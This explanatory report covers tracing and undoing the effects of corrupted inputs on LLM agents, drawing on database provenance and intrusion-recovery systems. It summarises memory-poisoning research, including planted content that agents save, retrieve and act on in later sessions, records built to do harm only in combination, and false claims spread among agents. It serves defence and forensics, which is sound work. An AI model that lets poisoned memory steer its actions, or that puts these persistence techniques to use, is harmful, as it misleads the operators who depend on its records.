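# Tracing Which Agent Decisions a Corrupted Input Influenced

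## What has to be traced: corrupted inputs, exposure and influence

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses actions and ordinary software carries them out. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and buy supplies. An agent doing this work takes in a lot of unchecked material, such as web pages, emails, price lists and its own earlier notes, and some of it is wrong. A *corrupted input* is a memory, document, message or tool result that is false, outdated or malicious. An agent may act on a corrupted input for weeks before anyone discovers it, and the people who run the agent then have to work out which of its later claims, memories and actions they can still trust.

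### How an agent works

The language model takes in text and produces text. It retains nothing between calls except what training fixed in its weights, so any other information it uses in a step must be in the *context window*, the limited amount of text it can process at once. The surrounding software fills the window with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and a record of the work so far. The model then outputs either an answer or a request for a *tool*, such as a web search, a database query or a payment. The software runs the tool, appends the result to the window and calls the model again. In *retrieval*, a search function picks passages that resemble the task from a document collection, and the software copies them into the window.

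Long jobs overfill the context window. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, says that a model recalls the contents of its window less accurately as the window fills, so problems start before it is full. Developers have several remedies. *Compaction* replaces a long history with a summary. A *sub-agent* handles one part of the job in its own window and returns only its result. *Long-term memory* is stored outside the window and persists after the session. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, it is a directory of files that Claude can create, edit and delete, and can read in later conversations.

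*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of content in long-term memory: facts about the user or the environment, records of past actions and their outcomes, and procedures that the agent can load when a similar task comes up. Developers often call these procedures *skills*. Dash and colleagues consider skills the most consequential place for bad content because they directly govern what the agent does.

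### How one bad item lasts

The security analyst David Kasabji, quoted in *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?* (O'Flaherty, 2026), says that a trick played on an assistant during a conversation usually loses its effect when the conversation ends, whereas a false fact in the assistant's memory may resurface weeks later. To last, a bad item must get out of the context window in which it first appeared, and the components just described provide several ways to do so.

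In the plainest case, the agent copies the item into memory and later sessions load it. Dash and colleagues planted malicious content in material that two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, processed during ordinary tasks. On average, OpenClaw saved the content in 34% of cases and Hermes in 67%. Once saved, the content affected the agent's behaviour in a later session in 17% of cases for OpenClaw and 65% for Hermes. Both agents ran on the same model, and Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to design. Hermes saves more freely and loads a snapshot of its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw consults memory only when it runs a search. The copy can also be stored in more than one place. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) sorts saved claims into user profiles, memory notes and reusable skills.

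Agents also often change an item when they save it. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) reports an audit of the memory stores of two personal agents. Of the stored proposals that the user had never acknowledged, 86–100% were recorded as confirmed information. One of the agents, OpenJarvis, kept the scope restrictions for only 4–11% of the stored proposals that had any.

Compaction can remove the visible signs of an item while preserving its effect. In *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) ran pairs of simulated discussions that differed only in whether one agent was told to be hostile or constructive. The agents worked from a running summary of each discussion. Even when a toxicity detector did not flag the summary of the hostile version, the agents using it wrote more toxic replies than their counterparts in the constructive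 version. The experiment tested tone and used an older model, gpt-4o-mini, so it doesn't show how often false facts would have a similar effect. Still, searching summaries for the offending words is likely to miss some of the influence.

An agent that distils its own experience into skills can derive new skills from older ones, because it has the older ones in view when it writes. In *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (Shang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), one faulty skill for handling conflicts in the version-control program Git led to two more, for merging and rebasing. After the researchers deleted the original, the agent kept using the other two and kept failing four of seven Git tasks.

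Finally, one agent can pass the item to another, by message or through a shared store like the one Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* offers. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built groups of six agents with private memories and a searchable collection of articles, and had one agent promote an invented claim. In one series, they silenced that agent after five rounds. Five rounds later, the other agents' acceptance of the claim had changed by less than one percentage point at every level of plausibility. They ran this withdrawal test only on two small models. While the promoter was active, larger models also accepted the claims, about 50% of them for GPT-5.5 agents and about 40% for Claude Opus 5 agents. Both models accepted less than 3% when the researchers presented the claims to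 them directly. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) also describes honest agents relaying false evidence after the deceiver has left.

None of this requires an attacker. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) let agents answer questions from a store of notes and write the answers back into it. In most runs, the initial false notes either became diluted or kept multiplying, sometimes until the store held almost nothing else. The rates depend heavily on the set-up. The experiment drew notes at random, and ranking them by similarity instead changed the share of runs that went bad by 50 percentage points.

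*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest measurement of persistence, following a single poisoned tool result through an agent's later sessions under five memory systems. Each session began with a fresh context window, so the poison could act only through memory. With the model GPT-5.6 Luna, four of the systems stored some form of the poison in about 98% of runs, and the fifth, Mem0, did so in 61%. The poison then returned to the context window in between 33% (Graphiti) and 90% (A-MEM) of later tasks. In A-MEM, about 40% of these returns involved entries that had picked up the poison after the original write, and 8% involved only such entries, so deleting the original memory would have left poison in other entries.

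The effect was much weaker when the memory store was already full of ordinary conversation. In that case, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in none of the later tasks with the memory system Letta, and in 1.5–5.3% of them with the other four systems.

### A purchasing agent and a false document

The distinctions that follow are easier to see in one case. A manufacturer runs an agent that buys parts from two approved suppliers, A and B. The agent reads document D, which contains the false statement that B's safety certificate has expired. It then takes these steps:

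- It stores memory m1: "B's safety certificate has expired."
- It drops B from the shortlist for a part, on the claim that B is ineligible (claim c1).
- It orders the part from A (order o1).
- It sums up the episode in a second memory, m2: "prefer A".
- Some weeks later, with m2 in its context window, it orders from A a different part, one that B has never stocked (order o2).

There is also something the agent does not do. It never asks B for a quote.

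Document D is the *root*, the corrupted item where tracing starts. Memory m2 mentions neither B nor any certificate. Like the stored proposals in the audit above, it no longer states the condition it depended on, so a search of the store for "certificate" would find m1 but not m2.

### Exposure, influence and support

A step has *exposure* to a corrupted input if that input, or something derived from it, was available to the model when it took the step. An investigator can determine exposure directly from a good enough log.

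A corrupted input has *influence* on a step if the step would have been different, or differently likely, without it. The clause about likelihood is there because a model's output varies from run to run. For an outcome *y* of the step, influence means that

P(*y* | with the input) ≠ P(*y* | without the input),

where the second case also lacks everything that the input brought about. Suppose the agent drops B in 95 of 100 runs with D and in 5 of 100 without it. D influenced the decision, although in a few runs the agent would have dropped B anyway. No ordinary log contains the second probability, since it belongs to a history that never took place.

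An item *supports* a claim or an action if its content gives a reason for it, whether or not the item caused it.

In the purchasing case, D influenced claim c1, because without D the agent had no reason to drop B. Order o2 was exposed, because m2 was in the window, but D did not influence it. B never stocked the part, so the order would have gone to A anyway. D also influenced the agent's failure to get a quote from B, which appears in no log because logs record only what happened. Without that quote, investigators don't know B's price and can't tell whether o1 would have gone to B.

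| Item | Exposed to D? | Influenced by D? | In the log? |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1, "certificate has expired" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| c1, B dropped from the shortlist | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| o1, first order from A | Yes | Unclear without B's price | Yes |
| m2, "prefer A" | Yes | Very likely | Yes |
| o2, part that B never stocked | Yes | No | Yes |
| Quote never requested from B | Yes | Yes | No |

Whether an input supports a decision is separate from whether the agent was exposed to it or influenced by it. Memory m1 seems to justify c1 until someone checks the certificate, and it still caused c1 even though it doesn't justify it. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of agent tracing by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), makes the same distinction, noting that a false memory can cause an action "while supporting nothing". An input can also support a decision it did not influence. A genuine inspection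 report on a failed delivery from B would support dropping B even if the agent had never opened it, and a manager who found that report might reasonably let c1 stand.

The gap between exposure and influence is large in practice. In four of the five systems that Yang and colleagues tested, only about a quarter of the tasks in which the poison came back ended with the agent doing what the attacker wanted; for Mem0 the share was 14%. When the researchers rewrote the poison to suit each memory system, the share for Letta rose from 24% to 64%, even though exposure rose only from 65% to 72% of later tasks. These counts cover only the behaviour that the attacker intended, so they probably understate influence in the wider sense. Exposure doesn't narrow the search at all for an agent built like Hermes, which loads its memory into every session, because every session after m1 enters the store is exposed.

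An investigator needs to find the *blast radius*, which is all the later claims, memories, decisions and outside effects that the corrupted input influenced. Investigators can usually compute a different set, the *descendants* of D in a *provenance graph*. This graph is a record of items and steps in which each link means that one was used to produce another, and the descendants of D are everything reachable from D by following the links forward. Order o2 is a descendant of D but is outside the blast radius. The blast radius includes the missing quote, which is not in the graph.

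### Tracing backward and tracing forward

Tracing backward starts from a harm and looks for its cause. An auditor who notices that the manufacturer overpaid on o1 goes back to c1, then m1, then D, and can stop there with an adequate explanation.

Tracing forward starts from a known cause and looks for its effects. B's sales office sends a valid certificate, and the manufacturer now wants to know what else D has changed. This search has no natural stopping point, and it has to find effects that nobody has complained about. It also needs different records from tracing backward. Anthropic's managed memory keeps an audit log that lets developers see which agent and session a memory came from, which helps with tracing backward. Tracing forward requires a list of every later step that used the memory.

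Investigations often need to trace both backward and forward. The auditor's path from o1 back to D does not pass through m2, which the agent wrote after the order, so an auditor who stopped at the root would leave "prefer A" in the store. The forward question is the main subject from here on.

### Two possible errors

If the list of affected items omits one that D influenced, the damage remains and may spread. For example, if m2 survives the clean-up, the agent continues to favour A and can write another memory favouring A with each new order. Shang and colleagues measured the effect of an incomplete clean-up. Their agent's success rate on 50 computer tasks peaked at 62.3%, then fell to 50.0% as its library grew to 179 skills. Deleting the eight harmful source skills recovered 1.7 of the 12.3 percentage points lost, while deleting all their descendants as well recovered 6.7. These differences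 are rough estimates because the confidence intervals around the success rates are about 30 points wide. The fuller clean-up also required information that an operator would normally lack, since existing skill libraries do not record which skills were in view when the agent wrote a new one.

Reviewers are more likely to miss corrupted inputs when they check items one at a time. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested records that look harmless when the agent saves them and do damage only when it retrieves them together or when a particular situation triggers them. A reviewer could approve two such records separately and miss the harm they do together.

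The opposite error is to discard something sound. Cancelling o2 would leave the manufacturer without a part it needs and correct nothing. For memories, *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports results from LinEra, a system that treats every source visible to the model as a dependency of the memory it writes. Deleting a source makes all the memories that depend on it unreadable. When the model wrote its memories from whole sessions, deleting 1% of the conversation turns made 73.0% of the memories unreadable. Under the same deletion rule, the loss was 3.8% when the model wrote from windows of four turns, because it had less text in view each time it wrote. Scores on questions about the conversations (F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer) fell from 27.8 to 13.8 with whole sessions and from 31.8 to 30.7 with short windows.

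An operator who removes everything exposed will catch most of the affected items that left a record, but will also discard sound work. Removing only items with demonstrated influence preserves more of that work but leaves more of the damage in place. The better policy depends on the item. The agent can rewrite a lost memory if its sources survive, but the manufacturer may not be able to replace a cancelled order before the production line needs the part.

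## Data provenance and database lineage tools

A database query combines a few operations with fixed rules, so software can compute which of its results depend on a given row and which would survive without it. If that row is corrupted, an operator can then often remove the damage without discarding everything that was exposed. Database researchers have studied this problem for more than twenty years under the names *provenance* and *lineage*. *Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) links interest in provenance to the web, where people copy and combine data that nobody controls centrally.

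### Why a result exists and where its values came from

A relational database stores data in tables, and a query builds a new table from existing ones, mostly with four operations. A *selection* keeps the rows that meet a condition. A *projection* keeps some of the columns and merges any rows that become identical. A *union* merges two tables, and a *join* pairs rows from two tables when the rows match in some column.

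Cheney and colleagues use a travel website as their example. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers, including BayTours (row t1). Another lists tours, including BayTours boat trips to Santa Cruz (t5) and Monterey (t6). A query joins the two tables to list the name and phone number of every agency that runs a boat tour. BayTours appears in the result once, and the *lineage* of that result row is the flat set of input rows that contributed to it: t1, t5 and t6.

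Suppose the Santa Cruz trip (t5) turns out not to exist. An investigator using lineage would count BayTours among the affected results, even though the Monterey trip (t6) keeps it in the query result. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) introduced a finer record. A *witness* is a set of input rows that is enough to produce the result row, and the row's *why-provenance* is a collection of witnesses, here {t1, t5} and {t1, t6}. Deleting t5 breaks only the first witness, so BayTours stays in the query result, whereas deleting t1 breaks both and removes it.

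Adding any irrelevant row to a witness gives another witness, so why-provenance includes only the witnesses that follow from how the query is written. Two queries that always return the same rows can therefore have different why-provenance. Cheney and colleagues show that a redundant self-join adds the witness {t, t′} alongside {t}. The minimal witnesses are the same for every equivalent query, and they are enough for tracing, because deleting t′ changes nothing as long as t remains.

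*Where-provenance* identifies the cells from which the query copied a value. The phone number in the BayTours result comes from the phone cell of t1. If that number is wrong, where-provenance can be used to find every copy of it. It won't help with the non-existent boat trip, because that tour row caused a row to appear in the result but none of its text was copied there.

### Provenance as algebra

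Green, Karvounarakis and Tannen (2007), in *Provenance Semirings*, showed that lineage is one case of a more general calculation. Every row carries an annotation, and each operation combines annotations by a rule:

- A join multiplies the annotations of the rows it pairs, because the result needs both.
- A union or projection adds the annotations of rows that merge, because each is an alternative way to get the result.
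- A selection multiplies by 1 if the row meets the condition and by 0 if it doesn't.

An annotation of 0 means the row is absent. A *commutative semiring* is a structure that obeys the laws of school arithmetic without subtraction, including 0 · *a* = 0. Green and colleagues proved that annotated tables satisfy a standard set of query identities, such as the rule that joins distribute over unions, exactly when the annotations form a commutative semiring.

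If each input row is annotated with its own name, the calculation produces a polynomial for every result. For BayTours, the polynomial is t1·t5 + t1·t6.

The manufacturer's purchasing database could work the same way. Suppose it lists a supplier as eligible in either of two cases: the supplier has a safety certificate on file (row *a*) from an accredited issuer (row *b*), or the manufacturer's own inspectors have passed the supplier (row *c*). A supplier that qualifies both ways has the provenance *a*·*b* + *c*. The certificate then turns out to be a forgery, so the investigator sets *a* to zero:

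*a*·*b* + *c* → 0·*b* + *c* = *c*

The supplier remains eligible because the inspection, *c*, still supports its eligibility. Without the inspection, the provenance would have been *a*·*b*, which becomes 0·*b* = 0, and the supplier would have to be removed from the list. The eligibility entry is a descendant of *a* in a provenance graph in both cases, but it has to be removed only in the second.

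| Record for the BayTours row | Content | After deleting t5 |
|---|---|---|
| Lineage | {t1, t5, t6} | Row counts as affected |
| Why-provenance | {t1, t5}, {t1, t6} | One witness remains, so the row stays |
| Polynomial | t1·t5 + t1·t6 | t1·t6 remains, so the row stays |
| Where-provenance of the phone number | Phone cell of t1 | No change |

Polynomials also record how often a query used each row. In an example from Green and colleagues, two results have the same lineage, the rows *r* and *s*, but different polynomials, 2*r*² + *rs* and 2*s*² + *rs*. An investigator who distrusts *r* would discard the first result and keep the second, because 2*s*² does not contain *r*. Green and colleagues also proved that substituting values into the polynomial gives the same answer as running the query on data annotated with those values, so an investigator can test one suspicion after another without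 rerunning the query. For example, if *r* occurs five times in the table and *s* once, 2*r*² + *rs* equals 55, the number of copies of the first result.

All the rows known to be false have to be set to zero together. *ProvSQL* (2025), which describes a system for tracking provenance, has an example in which Paris is in a result if at least two of three people's rows are present. The polynomial for this condition is *d*·*m* + *m*·*n* + *d*·*n*, with one variable for each row. Removing any one row leaves Paris in the result, so someone who checked three false rows separately would conclude that none of them mattered.

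### Keeping stored results up to date

Databases routinely use similar bookkeeping. A *materialized view* is a query result that the database stores to avoid recomputing it at every use. In *incremental view maintenance*, the system works out how a change to the source tables affects the view and updates only the affected part. If someone adds a row to one table of a join, the system only has to match the new row against the other table. Deletions take more care, because a stored row may have several derivations. One method keeps a count of them with each row. For a supplier with provenance *a*·*b* + *c*, the count starts at 2 and drops to 1 when the certificate is deleted, and the supplier leaves the view only when the count reaches 0. ORCHESTRA, a system for sharing data between organisations, keeps provenance for this kind of maintenance and, as Cheney and colleagues describe, also uses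 it to filter out updates from untrusted sources. Undoing a malicious transaction takes more than view maintenance, since later transactions may have read what it wrote and changed other source tables.

Simple counts go wrong when results can support one another. If two derived notes cite each other, both counts stay above zero after their only real source is deleted. Green and colleagues extended their algebra to recursive queries by summing over *derivation trees*, which trace a result back to input rows. Without the deleted source, neither note has a complete tree, so both disappear. Agents that write their answers back into the store they read from can easily create such loops.

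### Where the algebra stops

Green and colleagues' algebra covers *positive* queries, in which adding an input row can never remove a result. The purchasing agent's mistake involves a query that isn't positive. For example, a shortlist query might take the approved suppliers and subtract those with expired certificates. A false row saying that B's certificate has expired removes B, and deleting that row would bring B back. Searching the results' polynomials won't uncover this, because B has no row in the results and therefore no polynomial.

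Later work adds an operation called *monus*, a form of subtraction that stops at zero. B's place on the shortlist has the annotation *s* ⊖ *e*, where *s* is B's row among the approved suppliers and *e* is the false row about the certificate. The value is 1 ⊖ 1 = 0 when both rows are present, and *s* when *e* is set to zero. *ProvSQL* requires a semiring with this operation for queries that subtract one table from another. Researchers have disagreed about how far the approach extends. *Provenance for SPARQL queries* (2012) responds to an objection that existing semirings with monus cannot capture provenance for SPARQL, a query language for web data. *PUG* (2018) presents a system that explains both missing and present results, but an investigator still has to think to ask about the missing row.

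If a database averages the quotes for a part, a false quote changes the average but leaves the row in place, so knowing whether the row survives isn't enough. *Provenance for Aggregate Queries* (2011) extends the semiring framework to aggregate queries by annotating the numbers inside a row as well as the row itself. The system can then calculate the average without the false quote.

A *user-defined function* is code that a developer writes, in Python for example, and calls from a query. The algebra has a rule for joins but none for arbitrary code. *Lineage in Unity Catalog*, part of the documentation for the widely used data platform Databricks, states that such functions can obscure which input column fed which output column, and that the platform does not record tables that a function reads inside its own code. If a function read the certificate table this way, a search for everything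 downstream of that table would miss the function's results.

### The W3C PROV model

Much data comes from processes that are not queries. The W3C standard *PROV-DM* (2013) provides a general vocabulary for describing these processes. An *entity* is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a document. An *activity* happens over a period of time and acts on entities. An *agent*, in this vocabulary, is any person, organisation, running software or other thing that bears some responsibility for an activity. The main links record that an activity *used* an entity, that an activity *generated* an entity, or that one entity *was derived from* another.

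Document D, memory m1 and order o1 in the purchasing case are entities. The step in which the model read D and wrote m1 is an activity that used D and generated m1.

W3C defines an entity as having some fixed aspects, so it treats a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge as two entities. Likewise, an agent's memory file becomes a new entity each time the agent edits it. A graph with only one node for the file can't show whether a step read it before or after a false statement was added.

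W3C distinguishes use from derivation with the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The activity used the paint and generated the painting, but the painting would not normally count as derived from that paint. Derivation requires some influence as well as a chain of use and generation. PROV-AGENT adapts this vocabulary to AI agents. In an agent's record, a "used" link establishes exposure, while a "derived" link asserts something closer to influence. W3C's provenance data model, PROV-DM, does not specify how to decide whether one entity was derived from another, so that has to be determined by other means before a graph can record it. The model does rule out an entity affecting an activity before the activity began to use it.

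### How lineage tools collect their links

Commercial lineage tools mostly link whole tables or columns rather than single rows. OpenLineage is an open standard for recording lineage. It describes *datasets*, *jobs* such as a nightly script, and *runs*, which are single executions of a job. When a job runs, the software executing it sends an event that lists the datasets read and written. Optional attachments called *facets* can hold the job's source code or SQL text and the version of each dataset.

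Column-level lineage requires looking inside the job. Spark, an engine for large data-processing jobs, builds a logical plan containing the expressions that compute each output column. OpenLineage's Spark integration reads the dependencies from those expressions. The OpenLineage standard labels a dependency *indirect* when a column affects the output through a filter, join or sort without supplying the value. OpenLineage's *Column Level Lineage Dataset Facet* gives the example of a query that saves the slowest delivery. The delivery time depends directly on when the customer placed and received the order. The same two columns also indirectly affect the whole result, because the query sorts by delivery time to choose which order to save.

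A false certificate would usually affect orders by changing which suppliers pass a filter, and lineage tools differ on whether they record filters. Snowflake's *Data Lineage* documentation says that the cloud database's lineage leaves out tables used only for filtering or joining. If the manufacturer built an orders table from its supplier table and used the certificate table only to exclude suppliers, Snowflake would record no link from certificates to orders.

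Lineage tools also often record links that don't exist. Obuchowski, Moravec and colleagues, in *Toward More Precise Lineage*, describe a job that reads tables A and B and writes C and D, where A feeds only C and B feeds only D. OpenLineage originally linked every input to every output, which gives four links in this case, two of them false. OpenLineage's *Lineage Job Facet*, described in the documentation for version 1.53.0, lets the job list the actual sources of each output. Software reading the events should use these explicit links where they exist, then column-level lineage, and assume that every input feeds every output only when it has neither.

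Smaller gaps vary by product. Snowflake does not trace a value to its source if one query saves it in a variable and a separate query writes it to a table. Databricks does not preserve lineage when someone renames a table, and it keeps lineage links from transactions that the database later rolled back.

### Running an impact query

An *impact analysis* follows recorded links downstream from one object. Snowflake's GET_LINEAGE function takes the object's name and type, a direction and a number of levels. If TABLE_B derives from TABLE_A and TABLE_C derives from TABLE_B, a two-level downstream query on TABLE_A returns one row for the link from A to B, at distance 1, and another for the link from B to C, at distance 2. Each row can also include details of how the link arose, such as the identifier of the SQL query that moved the data.

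The limits of lineage tools matter more in an investigation than in routine use. Snowflake's GET_LINEAGE function goes at most five levels deep, so an investigator who needs to trace further has to query again from the objects at the last level. It cuts off results above ten million rows without a warning. If the system has no lineage information for an object, the function returns an empty table, just as it does for an object with no descendants. Snowflake keeps lineage for a year, which could be too short to trace a false record that someone added to a reference table long ago. In DataHub's *Lineage Impact Analysis*, the default view stops after one step and an export contains at most 10,000 records.

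The monitoring company Datadog uses "blast radius" as another name for impact analysis. In the stricter sense used here, the analysis returns descendants, and at the table level it may return far too many. Google Cloud's *Data lineage considerations for Knowledge Catalog* notes that lineage contains metadata about data movement, not the data itself. An investigator with only that metadata can't tell whether a job that read the certificate table read the false row, let alone whether the row changed anything.

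### What the tools record about AI pipelines

In AI systems, lineage tools most fully cover the data that goes into models. Feast's *Tracking Feature Lineage with OpenLineage* describes links from a data source to the features computed from it, and from those features to the service that supplies them to a model. Databricks records versions of trained models. For models called as a service, it also records which models each service uses and which table the service logs to. Snowflake covers training datasets and models too, but only for objects created after the feature was switched on, according to its *ML Lineage* documentation.

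More recently, Snowflake's *Data lineage for Cortex Agents* (2026), a September release note, announced lineage for agents built on its platform. The graph shows which tables and search services an agent can reach through its declared tools. Snowflake records these links when a developer creates the agent or commits a new version, so they don't show what the agent read on a particular day. The graph also has nothing downstream of the agent. If the purchasing agent ran on Snowflake and a price table turned out to be false, the graph would show that the agent had access to the table, but not the memories or orders that followed.

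Databricks announced in 2026 that its gateway for AI traffic captures calls to models and tools in a shared telemetry layer. This comes closer to recording what an agent did, although dependencies still have to be derived from the log of calls. Harel Shein, a member of OpenLineage's steering committee, was doubtful about using language models to extract lineage from documents. Shein told Bronstein (2026), in *How OpenLineage Is Becoming Infrastructure for the AI Era*, that their randomness "breaks an intrinsic part of the OpenLineage contract", because lineage used for compliance has to be reproducible.

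### When the operator is a language model

The text of a query shows how its output depends on its inputs. In the eligibility query, the certificate counts only together with its issuer's accreditation, and an inspection can replace both. A model call includes no such specification. A log may show that *a*, *b* and *c* were all in the context window when the model judged a supplier eligible, but not whether the provenance of that judgement is *a*·*b*·*c*, *a* + *b* + *c* or *a*·*b* + *c*.

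The two simple guesses remove either too much or too little. Multiplying everything in the window treats each item as necessary, so one false item invalidates every output of every step whose window contained it. LinEra follows this rule, which is why a small deletion removed most of its memories when the model wrote from whole sessions. Adding everything treats each item as sufficient by itself, so an output is kept until all its inputs have been removed, and the clean-up removes almost nothing.

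Even the right polynomial would establish less for an agent than for a database. In a database, if *c* remains, rerunning the query is certain to return the result. If an agent loses *a* but still has *c*, the claim may still have good support, but the model might have reached a different conclusion from *c* alone or looked for other documents. Agent repair therefore needs a separate check on whether the remaining inputs support the claim. The polynomial also shows only whether a result is present, while an input's influence on a model can be a change in how often the result appears, such as from 95 runs in 100 to 60.

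Where-provenance, which records where each value was copied from, fails because models rephrase their inputs. Memory m2, "prefer A", contains no text from document D, so where-provenance would not link the two.

Ordinary provenance tools still work before and after the model call. A database can trace a price from its source table to the tool result that entered the model's context window, and from the recorded order to the invoice. Retrieval is harder to trace, even though it is also ordinary software. If the search function returns the five most similar passages, the corrupted passage D may displace one with the correct expiry date. The log of retrieved passages will include D but not the passage it displaced.

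## How databases and operating systems trace and undo an intrusion

Undoing a malicious transaction requires a different method from view maintenance. Paul Ammann, Sushil Jajodia and Peng Liu published one in 2002. A *transaction* is a group of reads and writes that the database carries out either completely or not at all. Ordinary recovery cancels transactions that fail halfway, but a malicious transaction has usually finished long before anyone notices it, and by then other transactions have used its results.

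### Malicious transactions

One transaction depends on another if it read a value that the other was the last to write. A transaction counts as affected if a chain of such dependencies leads back to the malicious one.

Suppose the manufacturer's database holds the price of a part (*x*, $10), the budget for buying 100 of them (*y*), a delivery address (*z*) and the person who must approve the purchase (*w*). Four transactions run in order:

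| Transaction | Reads | Writes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 (malicious) | Nothing | *x* = $90 | Undo |
| T2 | *x* | *y* = 100 × $90 = $9,000 | Affected, undo |
| T3 | Nothing | *z* = new address | Keep |
| T4 | *y* | *w* = director, because *y* is over $5,000 | Affected, undo |

T4 never read *x*, but the false price reached it through *y*. The database restores *w*, *y* and *x* to their earlier values, starting with the latest change. The new address from T3 remains, whereas restoring a backup from before T1 would have erased it. Undoing T2 and T4 also removes legitimate work, because the purchase still needs a budget and an approver. Running them again with the correct price gives a budget of $1,000, which doesn't need the director's approval.

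An overwrite can stop the spread if it doesn't depend on the corrupted value. Suppose that between T1 and T2 a clerk's transaction, T5, sets *x* to $12 from a new price list without reading the old value. T2 then reads $12, so T2 and T4 are both sound. The repair must leave *x* at $12, because restoring the $10 from before T1 would erase the clerk's work. If T5 had raised the current price by 5%, it would have read $90 and written $94.50, and the damage would have spread through T5 to T2 and T4. An overwrite doesn't help transactions that had already read the corrupted value.

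This method needs a record of what each transaction read, but a database's ordinary recovery log mainly records writes. It also treats every read as if it affected the transaction's result. If T2 had only checked that the price was above zero, it would have produced the same result with $10 as with $90, but the method would still undo it.

### Tracing back to the break-in

An operating system has no such clear units of work. Programs run for days and share files, and an administrator usually starts from a symptom, such as a strange process, without knowing how the intruder got in. BackTracker, which researchers at the University of Michigan presented in 2003, works backward from the symptom. It logs *system calls*, which are requests that programs make to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to do things such as read a file or start another program. A process depends on any file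 it reads, and a file depends on any process that writes to it.

BackTracker goes through the log from the latest event to the earliest and keeps a time limit for every object it has found relevant. Suppose an administrator knows that file X was wrong by time 10. The log shows that process C wrote X at time 6, so C becomes relevant, with a limit of 6. C read file 2 at time 7, which was too late to affect what it wrote to X, so BackTracker ignores that read. C also read file 1 at time 5, and process B wrote file 1 at time 1, so file 1 and B both become relevant.

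The researchers tried this on a honeypot, a computer they had left open to attack. One day's log contained 155,344 objects and about 1.2 million events. Tracing back from an altered login program left 5,281 objects and 9,825 events, still too many to read. Filters reduced these to 24 objects and 28 events, which led back to the web server the attacker had come in through. Some filters drop files that nearly every session reads and writes, such as the list of logged-in users. An attack that passed through one of those files could disappear from the graph.

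BackTracker's developers expected tracing forward to be much harder than tracing backward. If an intruder changes the password file, everyone who logs in afterwards reads it, and every file they then modify looks contaminated. An intruder could also deliberately make every file on the machine look contaminated by touching them all.

### How Retro repairs a machine

Retro, a recovery system for Linux, follows links forward but reruns actions to find out where the effects stop. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2010), in *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution*, introduced it, and Kim (2014), in *Automatic intrusion recovery with system-wide history*, describes it at length. In Kim's main example, an intruder called Eve adds an account to the password file. The administrator later adds an account for a legitimate user, Alice, who logs in and starts work. Restoring the old password file would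 delete both accounts. Retro proceeds as follows:

1. During normal operation, it takes periodic snapshots of the file system and logs system calls with their arguments and results. These records form an *action history graph*, which links data objects, such as files, to actors, such as processes, through the actions that read or wrote them. The log holds enough detail about each action to run it again.
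2. The administrator finds the break-in, using a tool similar to BackTracker, and tells Retro which action to remove. Retro replaces it with a harmless one. Eve's write to the password file, for example, becomes a write of zero bytes.
3. Retro rolls the password file back to a snapshot from before Eve's write.
4. It then goes forward in time through the actions that wrote to the file or read from it. The command that added Alice runs again on the clean file, so Alice's account comes back and Eve's does not.
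5. Before rerunning an action, Retro compares its inputs with those in the log. If they are equivalent and none of the action's outputs needs rebuilding, Retro skips it and goes no further along that path.

The last step would achieve little if Retro compared only whole files. Alice's login program read the password file, which has changed because Eve's line is gone. Retro therefore uses *refinement*, recording the same event at more than one level of detail. The login program calls a library function to look up Alice's entry, and Retro records this call as a separate actor. During repair, Retro reruns the lookup, gets the same entry as before and does not rerun the rest of the login. The login was exposed to Eve's change, but the comparison shows that the change did not influence it. Similarly, Retro links two programs that use the temporary directory only if they use the same file name.

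Refinement in Retro assumes that the lookup function affects the login only through the value it returns. An intruder who exploited a bug in the function could take control of the login in some other way, and Retro would wrongly skip the login.

When an action must run again, Retro can often reuse much of the old result. Eve also adds a line to a script that makes PDFs, so that each use of the script restarts a malicious program. After restoring the script, Retro reruns it for everyone who used it. The script calls the real typesetting programs exactly as before, so Retro doesn't need to rerun them. The script no longer starts Eve's program, so Retro cancels that program's recorded actions and undoes their effects.

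A rerun can also diverge for reasons unrelated to the damage. Linux identifies each account by a number, and the number it assigned to Alice depended on whether Eve's account existed. Repeating the command on the clean file would have given Alice a different number, and Retro would have had to rerun her entire session. Kim changed the repair to try the original number first.

Some effects have already left the machine by the time repair starts. Retro can't take back what a user saw on the screen, so it emails the user the differences between the original output and the repaired output. This is a *compensating action*, a new action that offsets an irreversible effect. If repair changes what the machine would have sent over the network, the administrator has to either ignore the difference, send the new data, or resolve it manually.

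### What the tests found

Kim tested Retro on ten attacks: two real ones from a honeypot, two that the researchers designed to be difficult, and six from the evaluation of an earlier recovery system, Taser. Retro repaired all ten without undoing legitimate work or leaving part of an attack in place. Five repairs needed no help from a person according to the detailed results, though the thesis summary gives the number as six. In three others, someone had to tell Retro to ignore a login session that conflicted with the repair. In the last two, someone had to redo some work, such as using a web browser again after Retro removed a bad plug-in.

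Taser uses only the links to decide what to undo, and an administrator can choose among four policies that differ in how many kinds of link they follow. The policy that followed every kind undid legitimate actions in all six of Taser's own test cases. The policy that followed the fewest missed parts of the attack in four of them. For two of the attacks, none of the policies gave a correct repair.

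The comparison of inputs accounts for much of Retro's advantage. Kim counted the processes and files that Retro had to repair with the comparison switched on and off:

| Attack | With comparison | Without comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Changed administrator password (real) | 1 process, 4 files | 430 processes, 274 files |
| Erased log entries (real) | 59 processes, 40 files | 60 processes, 40 files |
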